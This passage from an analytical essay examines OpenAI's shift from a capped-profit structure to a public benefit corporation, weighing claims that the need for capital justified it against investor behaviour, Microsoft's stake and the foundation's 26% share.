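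Some of OpenAI's need for money after 2020 resulted from its earlier decision to take investors, so that need can't explain the decision. This weakens later versions of the necessity argument more than the original, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could have paid for larger models in 2019 without outside money.

### The new structure

In December 2024 OpenAI used the cost argument to justify a proposal to replace its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company that has to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. OpenAI said that investors wanted to back it but, at this scale of capital, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Under the proposal, the nonprofit would lose control of the company and spend its wealth on health care, education and science.

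OpenAI dropped part of that plan in May 2025 and completed the rest on October 28.

| | March 2019 | Proposed in December 2024 | Completed in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the company | The nonprofit's board | The company's own board | The nonprofit, which appoints and can replace the company's directors |
| Investors' returns | Capped, at 100 times for the first round | Ordinary shares | Ordinary shares with no cap |
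| What the nonprofit is owed | Everything above the caps | Shares at a fair valuation | 26% of the shares, and more if the price rises over tenfold in 15 years |

*Not for Private Gain* quotes a court filing in which OpenAI said that recent investors had insisted on conditions that would free them from their commitments, or let them take their money back with interest, if it did not simplify its structure. A financing led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of 2025. These terms made the new structure nearly unavoidable by that autumn, but OpenAI had agreed to them. TechTarget noted that OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 and closed a $40 billion round the next spring while the nonprofit was still in charge. So the old structure did not stop investors from funding OpenAI, although they expected OpenAI to replace it.

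One reason OpenAI gave for taking control away from the nonprofit was that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". *Not for Private Gain* answered that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so served the charity's purpose, and only lacked permission to favor them over that purpose.

Investors then funded OpenAI without that concession. OpenAI (2025) announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, following talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Ray Wang, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, expected fundraising to get only "a little harder". The SoftBank-led money arrived, and OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion. Five months before the announcement, the board had presented the change as part of what the next stage of fundraising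 required, but it proved unnecessary. This is some of the best evidence for the form objection because it is based on what investors did, not on a guess about what they might have accepted.

The nonprofit's remaining control may be weaker than it sounds. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all but one of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, with a second due to step back within a year. Organizers of the open letter wrote in Tech Policy Press that the mission would "play a much weaker role" under the plan as OpenAI first described it. Perhaps investors accepted the nonprofit's control because they didn't expect it to get in their way. They had some reason to think so. When the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, he was back within five days. Most of the pressure to reinstate him came from staff who threatened to leave and from Microsoft, which offered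 to hire them.

### Whether the same argument supports removing the caps

In 2019, the argument was that OpenAI needed capital and would give investors a limited return in exchange. Altman explained the limit in an interview that May. He said that if OpenAI succeeded, it might capture an almost unimaginable share of all future value, and "that is for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

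Altman's explanation for dropping the caps on investors' profits in May 2025 had little to do with computing. He wrote that a cap had made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Competition may well keep any single company's profits down, but if it kept OpenAI's below the caps, the caps would have cost investors nothing, and investors would have had little reason to want them removed.

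A better argument for ordinary shares is that OpenAI had come to compete for money as well as for researchers. In 2019, investors who wanted to back an independent laboratory trying to build AGI had few choices. By 2025 they could buy uncapped shares in Anthropic or xAI, so new investors might reasonably have refused a cap on returns that OpenAI's rivals did not impose.

That argument doesn't cover investors who had already paid. Microsoft's 27% was worth about $135 billion at the $500 billion valuation, while the old terms apparently capped its return at $92 billion, or $110 billion after one yearly increase. The comparison is rough because the first figure is the value of shares and the others are totals of future payments. Still, OpenAI gave up a limit on returns from money it had already received and largely spent, which it hadn't needed to do to attract Microsoft's original investment.

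OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to change its structure. Microsoft had held a veto over such changes since 2019, and Wetter testified that it covered this one. OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up, among other things, its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business. Because OpenAI had needed one large investor early on, Microsoft could demand better terms six years later.

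If a need for capital justifies whatever terms investors ask for, it puts no limit on those terms. OpenAI used that need to justify returns of up to 100 times investors' money in 2019 and unlimited returns by 2025. In December 2024 it also used the need for capital to defend a plan to end the nonprofit's control, though the nonprofit ultimately kept control.

### What the foundation got in exchange

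OpenAI replies that the charity ended up far richer than donors could have made it. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the charity's stake, worth about $130 billion, made it one of the best-resourced philanthropic organizations ever. The stake was worth about 940 times the $138.2 million the charity had raised in donations.

John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, also argued that without outside investors the nonprofit would own a larger share of a much smaller company. He said he would rather have 30% of $200 billion, according to *John Coates, OpenAI’s expert witness, is running a demolition derby* (2026).

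He is right about the choice between outside money and none. A charity limited to its own donations would almost certainly not own anything worth $130 billion. But supporters of the form objection are comparing different ways of raising the same money. If investors would have paid as much for a lower cap in 2019, or for a smaller share of the company in 2025, the charity would own more of an equally valuable company. It is reasonable to doubt that they would have in 2019, after OpenAI fell far short of its $500 million target, but OpenAI was in a much stronger position in 2025.

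The foundation also gave up its right to everything above the caps, and whether that was a good trade depends on how well OpenAI does. The total of the caps isn't public. Suppose it was $500 billion, and that under the old rules investors and staff would collect that much before the charity received anything.

| Total profits OpenAI eventually pays out | Charity's share under the caps | Charity's share at 26% |
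|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On these numbers, the new arrangement is better for the charity if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, but much worse if it becomes the most profitable company in history. OpenAI adopted the caps in case AGI created wealth on that scale. The extra shares would narrow the gap in the bottom row, but only if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

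The old rights were less valuable than they look, though, if other investors' caps were also due to grow by 20% a year. Microsoft's $92 billion cap would have passed $1.4 trillion after 15 increases. By accepting that growth in 2023 or earlier, OpenAI had already given up much of the caps' protection before it removed them.

So far the charity's wealth has mostly been on paper. Nadella testified in May 2026 that he was not aware of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before that March, or of any grants it had made, although it gave away $10 million in 2020. In March, Taylor (2026) described it in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* as only starting to use its new resources. It has committed $25 billion, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Unless it finds another source of cash, it will have to pay for most of that by selling shares or collecting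 dividends, so its programs now depend on how profitable investors expect OpenAI to be.
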